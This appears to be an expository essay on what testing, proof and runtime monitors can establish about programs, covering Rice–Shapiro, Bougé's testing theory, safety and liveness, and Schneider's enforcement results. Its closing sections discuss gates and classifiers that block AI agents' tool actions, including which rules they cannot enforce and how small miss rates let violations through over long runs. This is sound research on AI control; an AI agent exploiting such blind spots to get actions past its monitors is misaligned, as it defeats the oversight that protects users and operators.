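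The bound still lets us confirm some surprising properties. In Friedberg's example, finite tables fail to confirm the property for only one function, the one that is always 0. Hoyrup and Rojas found a property that finite tables cannot confirm for any function that has it. A sequence of 0s and 1s has this property if, for every n, some program shorter than n/2 + c bits outputs a sequence with the same first n places, where c is a suitable constant. Roughly, every beginning of the sequence compresses to half its length or less. If we have a k-bit program for the sequence, the condition holds once n/2 + c exceeds k, and we can confirm the finitely many remaining cases by searching for short programs. We can never confirm the property from runs alone, because any finite beginning might continue with a long stretch that has no pattern.

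Hoyrup showed that in a language where every program stops, a property of this kind is even decidable from code. Because every program stops, we can try them in order until we find the first that produces a given beginning. The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem therefore fails for such languages. Its proof doesn't carry over because Y contains an open-ended search, which these languages can't express.

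| Programs | Does code help in deciding a property? | Does code help in confirming a property? |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | no (Rice) | no (Rice, Shapiro) |
| All total programs | no (Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield, Tseitin) | sometimes (Friedberg), through the length bound only (Hoyrup and Rojas) |
| Programs in a language where every program stops | sometimes, through the length bound only (Hoyrup) | sometimes, through the length bound only (Hoyrup) |

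These results ignore running time. For efficient algorithms, researchers ask the corresponding question about *circuits*, networks of logic gates with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs. Trying every combination of inputs settles any question about a circuit's behaviour, but a circuit with 300 inputs has 2^300 combinations. Under the Black-Box Hypothesis, if an efficient algorithm can decide a property from the circuit itself, another efficient algorithm can decide it from black-box access and an upper bound on the circuit's size.

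Proving the hypothesis would also prove that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could tell from a circuit whether some input makes it output yes, whereas with black-box access one may have to try nearly every input. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) showed that counterexamples to the hypothesis of a fairly general kind would give an algorithm that solves this circuit problem faster than trying every input.

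### Proofs about one program

The theorems of Friedberg's time and of Hoyrup and Rojas concern *uniform* methods, which must work for every program that has the property, however it is written. Someone checking a single program can use features of its text that other programs for the same function lack.

*Static analysis* proves facts about a program's behaviour without running it. A simple version replaces numbers with the descriptions "even", "odd" and "unknown". If a program outputs 2 × x, the analysis proves that the output is always even, because an even number times anything is even. A program that outputs x + x computes the same function, but the analysis proves nothing about it, because "unknown" plus "unknown" is "unknown". The analysis is sound but not complete, and its result can depend on how the code is written.

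Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) proved a general result about this dependence on wording in *Elusive but Coverable*. They studied the programs for which an analysis of this type loses no precision on a given set of inputs. Unless the descriptions are trivial, no algorithm can list exactly these programs, but an algorithm can list a collection that contains, for each of them, a program with the same behaviour. Static analysis depends on the gap between behaviour and text, a gap that the Rice–Shapiro theorem makes irrelevant for uniform methods.

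Ordinary mathematical proof can go further than rules like these. For example, we know from the proof of the weaker Goldbach statement that a total program checking for exceptions to that statement always outputs 0, and so outputs only even numbers.

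## Testing and proving, 1970–1987

In 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that program testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The remark holds only under a few conditions, which people usually omit when they repeat it.

Suppose a specification lists the acceptable outputs for each input, and a tester runs a program on finitely many inputs without looking at the code. If the specification rules out some output on infinitely many inputs, Dijkstra was right that testing cannot show the absence of faults. For any inputs the tester chose, some other program gives the same answers on all of them and a wrong answer elsewhere. The Rice–Shapiro theorem extends this result to testers who also read the code, as long as they want one method that works for every correct program.

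The remark fails when the specification concerns only finitely many inputs. A program that reads a single byte has 256 possible inputs, so testing all of them can show that it is correct. The remark also fails for some other specifications. If a program only has to output 0 on at least one input, a single run can show that it does.

The claim that testing can show the presence of bugs also has conditions. The tester needs an *oracle*, a way to tell a wrong answer from a right one. If a program is faulty because it runs forever, it never produces an answer for the oracle to reject. Once the oracle does reject an answer, the program is certainly faulty. For this reason Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, argued that a theory of testing should concentrate on what we learn when a program passes.

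### When passing is enough

In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart tried to define the conditions under which a passed test proves a program correct. In Bougé's restatement, a tester chooses sets of inputs by some criterion, such as "include at least one odd number". The criterion is *reliable* if the program either passes all the sets that meet it or fails them all. It is *valid* if the program fails at least one of those sets whenever the program is faulty. A criterion that is both is *ideal*, and passing a single set that meets it proves the program correct. Validity implies that a faulty program would fail at least one set, and reliability implies that it would then fail them all, so a program that passes one cannot be faulty.

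Suppose a program should output x² but outputs 2x. It is right only on 0 and 2. The criterion "use only 0 and 2" is reliable but not valid, because every such set passes. "Use at least one number" is valid but not reliable, because the set {2} passes and the set {3} fails. "Use at least three different numbers" is ideal, because every such set fails.

But we know that the last criterion is ideal only because we know what the program does. For a correct program, every criterion is ideal. To show that a criterion is ideal for an unfamiliar program, we need a fact about all its inputs, which is the kind of fact we hoped to get from the tests. Bougé calls this part of the work "transcendental", in contrast to running the test cases, which a machine can do.

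Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin asked in 1982 when sufficient test data exist, and whether an algorithm can generate or recognise them. They related both questions to the problem of deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Budd had also worked on *mutation testing*, in which a tester makes many small changes to a program and checks that the tests tell each altered version from the original. If a program accepts customers who are "at least 18", one altered version accepts those who are "more than 18", and only the input 18 separates them. Testers hope that competent programmers make small mistakes, so that either the program or one of its altered versions is correct. If so, the program is correct when it passes tests that separate it from every altered version that behaves differently.

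For any program and finite list of alternatives, some finite test set distinguishes the program from every alternative that behaves differently, because one separating input for each is enough. But no algorithm can always find such a set, even for a total program p and a single total alternative q. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether p and q are equivalent by checking whether they agree on those tests, and equivalence of total programs is undecidable. Nor can an algorithm always recognise a sufficient test set, because the empty set is sufficient for p and q exactly when they are equivalent. Mutation testers face this problem when an altered version survives every test and they can't tell whether their tests are too weak or the change made no difference to the program's behaviour.

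Sometimes the tester has an executable specification, a second program that defines the right answers. The tester then compares the two programs on examples to prove that they are equivalent, or at least to collect statistical evidence that they are. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) identify this with the first of Budd and Angluin's two notions of correctness.

### Putting the assumptions on the table

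Bougé's own theory includes the tester's assumptions about the program in the test. He defines a *battery* as a set of hypotheses together with a sequence of finite tests, each at least as demanding as the one before. A battery is acceptable if every correct program passes all its tests, and if the hypotheses and the tests together imply the specification.

His example is a program F that should output the whole-number part of the square root of x, so that F(x)² ≤ x < (F(x) + 1)² for every x. The obvious tests check the inputs 0 to n, for larger and larger n. A program that passed all infinitely many tests would be correct. But we can't formally derive "F is right on every input" from the statements "F is right on 0", "F is right on 1" and so on. A derivation is finite, so it uses only finitely many of these statements, and a program can satisfy those and still fail on another input.

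Bougé turned this into a theorem. If a specification has finitely many axioms, and the hypotheses together with all the tests prove it, then the hypotheses together with one of the finite tests prove it. So if no single test is enough under the given hypotheses, an endless sequence of tests is not enough either, and another hypothesis is needed.

He gives two hypotheses that testers often make without saying so. Under the *regularity hypothesis*, a program that is right on all inputs up to some number k is right on all inputs. Under the *uniformity hypothesis*, a program that is right on one input is right on all of them. People rely on uniformity when they test one input for each path through the code. Passing a test on a single random input proves the program correct if we assume uniformity, and passing on the first k + 1 inputs does if we assume regularity. Bougé's theory treats these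 two batteries as equivalent because both lead to the whole specification, although few people would trust them equally. They differ in how plausible their hypotheses are, which has to be judged from outside the theory. In the extreme case where we assume that the program is correct, the empty test is acceptable.

Bernot's *Testing Against Formal Specifications* develops the same idea and adds the oracle as an explicit third component. Bernot also concludes that if a program passed its tests but is found to be wrong after release, one of the hypotheses was false.

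*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives almost identical programs in OCaml and Haskell for the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n. On input 30, the Haskell version gives the correct 33-digit number and the OCaml version gives 458793068007522304. OCaml's usual whole numbers have 63 bits, and the largest factorial that fits is that of 20, so the OCaml version is right on every input from 0 to 20 and wrong from 21 onwards. A tester who stopped at 20 would have seen no errors, and the regularity hypothesis with k = 20 would have been false.

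Properties such as "outputs 0 on some input" don't fit the theory. One run can confirm such a property, but Bougé calls it untestable because, for any finite set of test inputs, some program with the property outputs 0 only on an input outside the set and so fails the test. Assuming that 0 must appear by input k, if at all, would exclude correct programs that first output 0 on input k + 1.

### Classes that finitely many tests can settle

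A hypothesis about a program restricts which programs it could be. In *A Recursion Theoretic Approach to Program Testing* (1987), Cherniavsky and Smith represent such a hypothesis as a set of programs. They look for a finite sample of inputs and outputs that rules out every program in the set that doesn't compute the intended function. Whether such a sample exists depends on the set. If the set contains all total programs, no finite sample is enough for any function, because some program in the set matches the sample but gives a different output on another input.

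Testing does work for polynomials of limited degree. The degree is the highest power of x that occurs, so x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1 has degree 3. A polynomial of degree at most d is determined by its values at any d + 1 different points. Suppose two such polynomials agree at d + 1 points. Their difference also has degree at most d, and it is zero at all those points. Each point r where a polynomial is zero gives it a factor (x − r), and a polynomial of degree at most d has at most d such factors unless it is zero everywhere. So the difference is zero everywhere, and the two polynomials are the same.

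One program computes `(x+1)*(x+1)*(x+1)`, and a rewritten version computes `x*x*x + 3*x*x + 3*x + 1`. Neither has loops or branches, and we can tell from the text that neither result can have degree above 3, so four tests are enough to determine whether they are equivalent. On inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, both output 1, 8, 27 and 64, so they agree on every number. Three tests would not be enough. If we add `x*(x-1)*(x-2)` to the rewritten version, its outputs on 0, 1 and 2 stay the same, but it outputs 70 on input 3.

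Without a limit on the degree, no finite sample works. For any finite set of tested inputs, we can add to the correct polynomial another that is zero on all of them and not zero elsewhere, and the result passes every test but is wrong. Cherniavsky and Smith compare testing with *inductive inference*, the automatic construction of programs from examples, which can succeed without such a limit. A learner that sees the values of an unknown polynomial one after another can always guess the polynomial of lowest degree that fits so far. The guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again, but the learner can't tell when this has happened, because the next value might require a higher degree.

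Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000) describe other classes with complete finite test sets in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*. The programs in these classes are recursive, meaning they call themselves on other inputs, and for each class one finite test set distinguishes any two different functions.

Another standard example is the *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It reads a word one letter at a time, moving from state to state, and accepts or rejects the word according to the state it ends in. If two automata with 10 states each are not equivalent, there is a word of at most 18 letters that one accepts and the other rejects.

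The proof starts with all 20 states in one group. A word separates two states if an automaton starting in one accepts the word and an automaton starting in the other rejects it. The empty word splits the group into accepting and rejecting states. If all 20 states are of the same kind, the two automata are equivalent. Otherwise, the proof allows words of one letter, then two letters, and so on, and splits a group whenever a word separates two of its states. If allowing one more letter splits nothing, longer words won't either, because a word separates two states only when its first letter leads them to two states that the rest of the word separates. So each extra letter creates at least one new group until the splitting stops. There are 2 groups at the start and there can't be more than 20, so at most 18 extra letters can cause splits. If any word separates the two automata's starting states,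 then a word of at most 18 letters does.

A two-letter alphabet gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^18 = 524,287 words of at most 18 letters, including the empty word. A tester who trusts one automaton, and knows that the other has at most 10 states, can run both on all of these words. If the results always match, the tester has proved by testing alone that the second automaton has no bugs.

This method depends on knowing how many states the suspect automaton could have. An automaton that rejects every word and one that accepts only a single 19-letter word agree on all 524,287 tests. The second automaton needs 21 states, 20 to track how many letters have matched and one for words that can no longer match. If the suspect automaton could have 20 states instead of 10, the tests would have to include words of up to 28 letters, or 536,870,911 words in all. Test sets that exploit the structure of the trusted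 automaton are much smaller, but they still grow exponentially with the number of extra states the suspect might have.

If we can read both automata, we can avoid most of this work by following them side by side. At most 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of states can occur, and we check whether any reachable pair contains one accepting and one rejecting state. Reading the code doesn't let us answer any new questions here, but it greatly reduces the computation needed.

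### What a sound proof system misses

In both examples, somebody had to prove that the tests were sufficient. A proof can also establish that a program is correct without any tests. In a formal proof system, the axioms and rules are exact enough for a machine to check every step, so a proof serves as a *certificate*, finite evidence that a machine can verify in finite time.

The programs that a sound proof system certifies as never outputting 0 form a confirmable set. To confirm that a program is in this set, a machine lists all finite texts in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof that the program never outputs 0, and outputs yes when it finds one. Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, use the more general fact that an algorithm can list all the theorems of a theory of this kind.

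The Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that the programs that never output 0 do not form a confirmable set. The set of programs that a proof system can prove never output 0 is confirmable, so the two sets differ. If the system is sound, it must therefore fail to prove this property for some programs that have it.

There must be infinitely many of these missed programs. If there were only 40, an algorithm could contain a list of them, even if we had no idea how to find them. The algorithm would output yes for any program on the list and search for a proof for any other. It would confirm exactly the programs that never output 0, which is impossible. No algorithm can list exactly the missed programs either, because running it alongside the search for proofs would also confirm exactly the programs that never output 0.

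The same argument works for every property that is refutable but not confirmable, and so for any requirement of the form "never does X" that some programs meet and others break. It is a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, applied to programs. But it does not show which programs the system misses or how long the shortest one is.

It also doesn't show that no proof exists for any particular correct program. If a program never outputs 0, some sound system proves this, if only because we can add the sentence "this program never outputs 0" to the axioms. The system stays sound exactly when the sentence is true, so this doesn't help someone who wants to find out whether it is.

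Case and Ralston showed that the missed programs need not be tangled or unnatural. For any program p and any sound theory T that includes basic arithmetic, they construct a program that computes the same function as p, although T contains no proof that it does. T could even be the set theory in which most mathematics can be written. The new program is longer than p by at most a small constant factor, and slower by a similar factor once we count the time needed to read the input.

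If p stops on infinitely many inputs, the new program is this one, which refers to its own text in the same way as program Y in the proof of the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem:

```
Q, on input x:
    search for x steps for a proof in T that Q and p
        compute the same function
    if the search has found one: output p's result on x, plus 1
    otherwise: output p's result on x
```

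Suppose T contained such a proof, and the search found it after k steps. Since T is sound, Q and p would compute the same function. But on every input from k onwards on which p stops, Q would output 1 more than p, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists, the search always fails, and Q always outputs p's result. If p stops on only finitely many inputs, a variant of Q that outputs 0 when it finds a proof works instead, because finding one would make the variant stop on infinitely many inputs. Case and Ralston slow the search down until it takes time proportional to the length of the input, so it adds little to the running time.

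This argument proves that Q is equivalent to p, but T can't prove it, because the argument assumes that T is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove its own soundness. A stronger theory that includes the soundness of T as an axiom does prove that Q and p are equivalent, but the construction then gives another program whose equivalence to p is unprovable in the stronger theory.

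Proofs, like tests, rest on hypotheses. Bernot remarks, without giving a count, that more than half of the factorial programs proved correct accept negative numbers and loop forever on them. The proofs covered only inputs of 0 or more.

### A program cleared in November 2026

The *Riemann hypothesis*, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the points where a certain function of complex numbers, the zeta function, equals zero. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, they should all have real part 1/2. Stated like this, it does not look like a claim about a program that never does something. But in 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published a proof that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers:

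> σ(n) ≤ H_n + exp(H_n) · ln(H_n) for every n from 1 upwards

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, H_n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, exp is the exponential function and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds.

A program can search for a violation. The right-hand side usually has infinitely many decimal places, so the program approximates it and rechecks each n with increasing precision.

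```
for k = 1, 2, 3, …:
    for each n from 1 to k:
        compute the right-hand side for n with an error below 1/2^k
        if σ(n) exceeds the result by more than 1/2^k:
            output n and stop        (the alarm)
```

If some n violates the inequality, the error eventually becomes small enough for the program to detect the violation. If none does, the program runs forever. As with the Goldbach program, one alarm could have proved it faulty, but no number of rounds without an alarm could have proved it correct.

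Levent Alpöge's Lean proof, a library of 17 million lines, covers both the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized version. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib certified on 21 November 2026 that both the statement and the proof are correct. Together with Lagarias's theorem, the proof implies that the search program never raises an alarm.

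The certificate is finite, but it is hard to imagine anyone reading it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the exported proof at about 61.6 gigabytes. One independent checker accepted all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. To guard against the kind of misleading statement that Karazoupis built for Goldbach's conjecture, the Lean and Mathlib communities put Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

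One checker checked the library's 175,187 modules separately and reached its default step limit on five of them. It accepted all five after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. Sutherland records this outcome as "not a rejection".

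## Safety, liveness and monitors, 1977–2026

A web server or an operating system should keep running, so it has no final answer to check, and people care about what it does along the way. We describe such a program by its *runs*, where a run is the sequence of steps, possibly endless, that the program takes on one input. We will use a finite record of a run where we have so far used a finite table of inputs and outputs.

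*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided program requirements into two types. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property states that something must happen. Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that a program never stops with a wrong answer, which is a safety property, and that it stops, which is a liveness property. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport recalled that he had to generalise both properties because few algorithms that run several processes at once are supposed to stop.

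His main example is a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages. A producer puts messages in and a consumer takes them out, and the two may take their steps in any order. The safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. In the simplest version, the producer counts the messages it puts in and the consumer counts those it takes out. The producer waits while the counts differ by the buffer's size, and the consumer waits while they are equal.

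Each process updates its count only after moving the message, so the difference that the producer reads is never below the true number of messages, and the difference that the consumer reads is never above it. If the producer finds room, the room is still there when the producer acts, because the consumer can only make more. This argument covers every order of steps and runs of any length. It establishes an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Liveness proofs usually rely instead on a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, such as the number of jobs ahead of ours in a queue. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, formally explained why the two types of property call for different types of proof.

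### Bad prefixes

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that computer scientists now use. It treats a run as an endless sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set.

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning such that every run with that beginning violates the property. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states is the beginning of some run that satisfies it.

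"Two processes never use the printer at the same time" is a safety property, and a bad prefix ends when both use it. "Every process that asks for the printer eventually gets it" is a liveness property, because a process that has waited for a year may still get its turn.

The definitions cover every sequence of states, including those the program could never produce. Even if a program has entered an obvious infinite loop, its record so far is not a bad prefix for "the run stops", because some other sequence of states begins the same way and then stops. To conclude that this program won't stop, we have to look at its code.

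### Splitting a property in two

Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Take "the program answers every request and deletes nothing". A run that deletes something has a bad prefix, but a run that deletes nothing and ignores one request forever has none. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The two properties are:

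- Safe(P), which contains every run that has no bad prefix for P;
- Live(P), which contains every run that satisfies P, and also every run that has a bad prefix for P.

A run that satisfies P is in both sets. A run in both sets has no bad prefix, so it must satisfy P to be in Live(P). The intersection is therefore P.

Safe(P) is a safety property because any run outside it has a bad prefix, and every run with that prefix is also outside it. Live(P) is a liveness property because any finite sequence of states can be extended to a run in Live(P). If some run that satisfies P begins with the sequence, that run is in Live(P). Otherwise, the sequence is a bad prefix, and every run that begins with it is in Live(P).

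In the example, any record without a deletion could continue with answers to all outstanding requests and no further events. So the bad prefixes are exactly the records that contain a deletion. Safe(P) is "the program deletes nothing", and Live(P) is "the program answers every request or deletes something". The more natural split into "deletes nothing" and "answers every request" also works, since "answers every request" is a liveness property.

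The split can be less obvious than this, because a record can be a bad prefix before the program has done anything wrong. Suppose a program must answer every request and delete nothing, but a customer can ask it to erase an account, and the only possible answer is to erase it. Once such a request arrives, the program can no longer meet both requirements, so the record is already a bad prefix.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two possible states. For example, "the program deletes nothing" is equivalent to the combination of these two:

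- the program deletes nothing, or the machine eventually stays off for good;
- the program deletes nothing, or the machine eventually stays on for good.

After any finite record, the machine could stay off or stay on for good, so no finite record refutes either statement alone. But a single deletion shows that they cannot both be true. A list of requirements can therefore be refutable as a whole even if no single item on it is.

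### Observations and open sets

These ideas have a close counterpart in *topology*, the mathematical study of continuity. A topology on a set specifies which of its subsets are *open*. Any union of open sets must be open, and so must any intersection of finitely many open sets. A set is *closed* if the elements outside it form an open set. On the number line, the numbers greater than 0 form an open set, so the numbers less than or equal to 0 form a closed set.

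Vickers (2008), in *Issues of logic, algebra and topology in ontology*, builds on ideas of Michael Smyth and Samson Abramsky to explain the rules for open sets in terms of observation. Open sets represent the properties that we can establish by observation. We can establish "A and B" by observing A and then B, and "A or B or C or …" by observing any one of them, even if the list is infinite. But we could never finish observing every item on an infinite list, so the rules allow only finite intersections.

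They don't allow negation either, because of the asymmetry that Popper described. Vickers points out that seeing a lion at the zoo establishes "there is a lion", but not seeing one doesn't establish "there is no lion".

Alpern and Schneider call a set of runs open if it is a union of sets that each contain all the runs with a given finite beginning. The safety properties are then exactly the closed sets, and the liveness properties are the *dense* sets, which overlap every non-empty open set. The decomposition theorem becomes the standard topological fact that every set is the intersection of a closed set and a dense set.

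The Rice–Shapiro theorem is the corresponding result for partial functions. The open sets are again unions of basic sets, each consisting of all the functions that contain a given finite table. This is the Scott topology, named after the logician Dana Scott. In Korovina and Kudinov's version of the theorem, a property is confirmable exactly when it is *effectively open*, meaning that an algorithm can list finite tables whose basic sets together make up the property. Refutable properties are the complements of confirmable ones, so they are closed. The silent program belongs to only one open set, the set of all functions.

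The word "effectively" is needed because, as Escardó (2004) notes in *Topology via higher-order intuitionistic logic*, confirmable properties are open but some open properties are not confirmable. One example is the property "on input 0, the program outputs the number of a program that runs forever on its own number". Every function with this property contains a one-row table that guarantees it, so the property is open. But we can't confirm it, because that would mean confirming non-halting. The union of a list of confirmable properties is sure to be confirmable only if an algorithm can produce the list, so strictly speaking the confirmable properties do not form a topology.

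A finite record of a run includes the steps at which nothing happened, so it can establish that a program output nothing in its first 1,000 steps. A finite table of a partial function's inputs and outputs can't establish this.

### One run and all runs

A claim about one run is easy to confuse with a claim about a program, which covers its runs on all inputs, and the answers may differ between the two.

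| Claim | Confirmable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|
| This run stops | yes | no |
| The program stops on every input | no | no |
| This run never deletes a file | no | yes |
| The program never deletes a file on any input | no | yes |
| This run answers every request | no | no |

A refutable claim about one run stays refutable when we add "on every input", because one bad input refutes it and dovetailing will find one if it exists. A confirmable claim generally doesn't stay confirmable, because we would have to confirm it separately for infinitely many inputs. The claim in the last row is neither refutable nor confirmable, because requests may keep arriving forever. No finite record shows that the program will answer the later requests or that it will never answer an earlier one.

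The table also shows that some liveness properties can be confirmed. "This run stops" is a liveness property, and we confirm it by seeing the run stop. The definition of liveness requires only that no finite record can refute the property.

Whether a confirmable claim stays confirmable when we add "for every input" depends on the set of inputs. Escardó calls a set *compact* if, whenever a property of its members is confirmable, the statement that all its members have the property is confirmable too. Finite sets are compact, and so are some infinite sets, but the set of whole numbers is not.

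Suppose a program's only input is a series of coin tosses, which it reads one at a time for as long as it runs. If it stops for every endless sequence of tosses, we can confirm this by exploring all its possible runs, which form a tree that splits in two at each toss. The tree must be finite, because whenever an infinite tree splits, at least one side is infinite, and by always following an infinite side we would get a sequence of tosses for which the program never stops.

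### What a deadline changes

As with the invoice program, a deadline makes "the program answers every request" refutable. In terms of runs, the deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the limit is 1,000 steps, a run has a bad prefix once a request has gone that many steps without an answer.

In some cases a deadline makes a property decidable. A program that reads its input one symbol at a time can read at most 100 symbols in 100 steps. If there are only two symbols, we can find out whether it always stops within 100 steps by running it on all 2^100 strings of 100 symbols. This would take about 10^30 runs, so the check is possible only in principle.

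The deadline rules out some programs that met the old requirement, such as one that always answers after 1,001 steps. A longer deadline doesn't solve the problem in general, because a program that takes n steps to answer its nth request answers every request but eventually misses any fixed deadline. So no requirement with a fixed deadline is equivalent to "answers every request", and whoever sets a deadline has to judge how long a wait is acceptable.

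### What a monitor can enforce

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever write to a protected part of the disk. Operating systems prevent such writes anyway by checking each attempt as it occurs. A *monitor* is a mechanism that follows a program's run and intervenes before an action breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can observe only the steps so far and respond only by terminating the program.

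He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It must not let a violation pass on the chance that the program will correct it later, because the program might stop first. Any rejection also happens after finitely many steps, so every rejected run has a finite beginning that justifies the rejection.

Schneider describes monitors as simple machines that change state as the program runs. To enforce "send no messages after reading a file", a monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program first reads a file, and from then on it terminates the program if the next step would send a message. The monitor must intercept every way of sending a message, some of which may be hard to find, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor.

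Another of his examples is an online shop. A monitor can ensure that, once a customer has paid, the seller's program does nothing except deliver the service. It can't ensure that the customer gets the service, because the program may stop as soon as it has the money.

Deadlines pose a similar difficulty. "Nobody waits more than 1,000 steps for the printer" is enforceable, because the monitor can terminate the program at step 1,000. The program then never breaks the rule, but nobody gets the printer either. "Nobody waits more than 10 seconds" is also a safety property, but this type of monitor can't enforce it, because terminating the program doesn't stop the clock.

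A monitor makes a run safe without showing whether the program itself is safe. If we monitor the Goldbach program and stop it just before it would raise an alarm, the monitored program never raises one, but we still don't know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

This doesn't conflict with the Rice–Shapiro theorem, because we have replaced the program with another one. Suppose we wrap each program in code that loops forever whenever the program is about to output 0. No wrapped program outputs 0, and we can recognise a wrapped program by its text. Wrapping a program that already never outputs 0 doesn't change the function it computes. An algorithm can therefore list a wrapped program for every computable function that never outputs 0, even though no algorithm can list all the programs that never output 0.

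*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compared monitors with checks that accept or reject every program before it runs. Those checks can enforce exactly the decidable properties. A monitor can enforce a property only if every violation has a bad prefix and the monitor can recognise bad prefixes. "Never start a job that will run forever" is a safety property, since the bad prefix ends when the program starts such a job. But a monitor would have to solve the halting problem to decide which jobs to block.

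Mahesh Viswanathan first proved that, with this condition added, Schneider's class consists of exactly the refutable properties of programs. Hamlen and his colleagues showed that a monitor can't enforce all of these properties, partly because its own intervention may break the rule. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce "the program never terminates", although one termination refutes that property.

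The other reason is timing. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program, which must never use it again after announcing that it has finished. After the announcement, the service lends the resource to another program and cannot take it back. A monitor can detect a later use by the first program, but by then both programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the announcement whenever the program might use the resource afterwards, and no algorithm can determine that in general.

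Hamlen and colleagues therefore also require that some algorithm can rewrite every program to obey the rule, without changing the behaviour of programs that already obeyed it. They argue that monitors can enforce exactly the refutable properties that meet this requirement. Confidentiality is not among them, because it depends on comparing two possible runs and a monitor follows only one.

Checking a program before it runs still has advantages. The check doesn't slow the program down, and it finds problems before any work has started. A monitor may stop a program halfway through a task, and someone then has to undo the finished part.

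### A gate in front of an AI agent

AI agents are language models that act through tools, for example by sending emails or transferring money. Nobody can reliably undo these actions, so developers often place a monitor called a *gate* in front of the tools to allow or block each action before it takes effect. Unlike the monitors that Schneider studied, a gate doesn't have to terminate the agent, which can propose something else after a block.

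Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which rules a gate can enforce, using an assistant with three rules as an example:

- never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list;
- never transfer more than a fixed total to the same recipient in one day;
- send nothing after the user has withdrawn access.

In Ray's definition, a gate enforces a rule if it never lets a violation through and never interferes with a run that obeys the rule. Ray proved that a gate that always has correct information about each proposed action can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property that allows at least one run, and an algorithm can recognise the prefixes that are not bad.

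Only safety properties qualify, because any other kind of rule has a violating run with no bad prefix. Every finite beginning of that run is also the beginning of a run that obeys the rule. The gate must not interfere with runs that obey the rule, so it has to allow each action in turn and therefore allows the entire violating run.

The transfer limit and the withdrawal of access are easy to enforce. For the limit, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If the limit is $500 and the assistant has already sent a recipient $300 that day, the gate allows a transfer of $200 but blocks one of $250. For the withdrawal of access, the gate only needs to store whether the user has withdrawn it.

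By contrast, no gate can enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". If the gate allows a payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but only if the payment can wait.

A gate can enforce a rule even when nobody can determine whether the rule will ever block anything. Ray considers rules with two counters that can go up and down and be compared with 0. Two such counters can simulate any program, so one can write a rule that blocks an action only if a given program stops. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every such rule whether it could ever block an action. An algorithm can decide this for rules whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits, such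 as the transfer limit and the withdrawal rule.

### When a classifier judges the action

The rule about personal information is different, because enforcing it requires determining whether an email contains any. In practice a *classifier*, often another language model, scores how likely each action is to break the rule, and the gate blocks actions that score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but blocks more harmless actions. For a given classifier score, a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 determines the fewest false blocks possible at each rate of missed violations.

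Small miss rates add up over a long run. If a classifier misses each violation independently with a 1% chance, and an agent attempts 20 violations in a run, at least one gets through in about 18% of runs.

We can choose the threshold to guarantee a limit on the miss rate. Suppose we have scores for 99 actions that break the rule, and we block any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them. If the next violation is like a random draw from the same pool, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. Ray uses this method to limit the probability that a run includes a missed violation. The guarantee holds on average over many runs and many possible sets of examples, and it no longer holds if the violations in actual use are unlike the examples.

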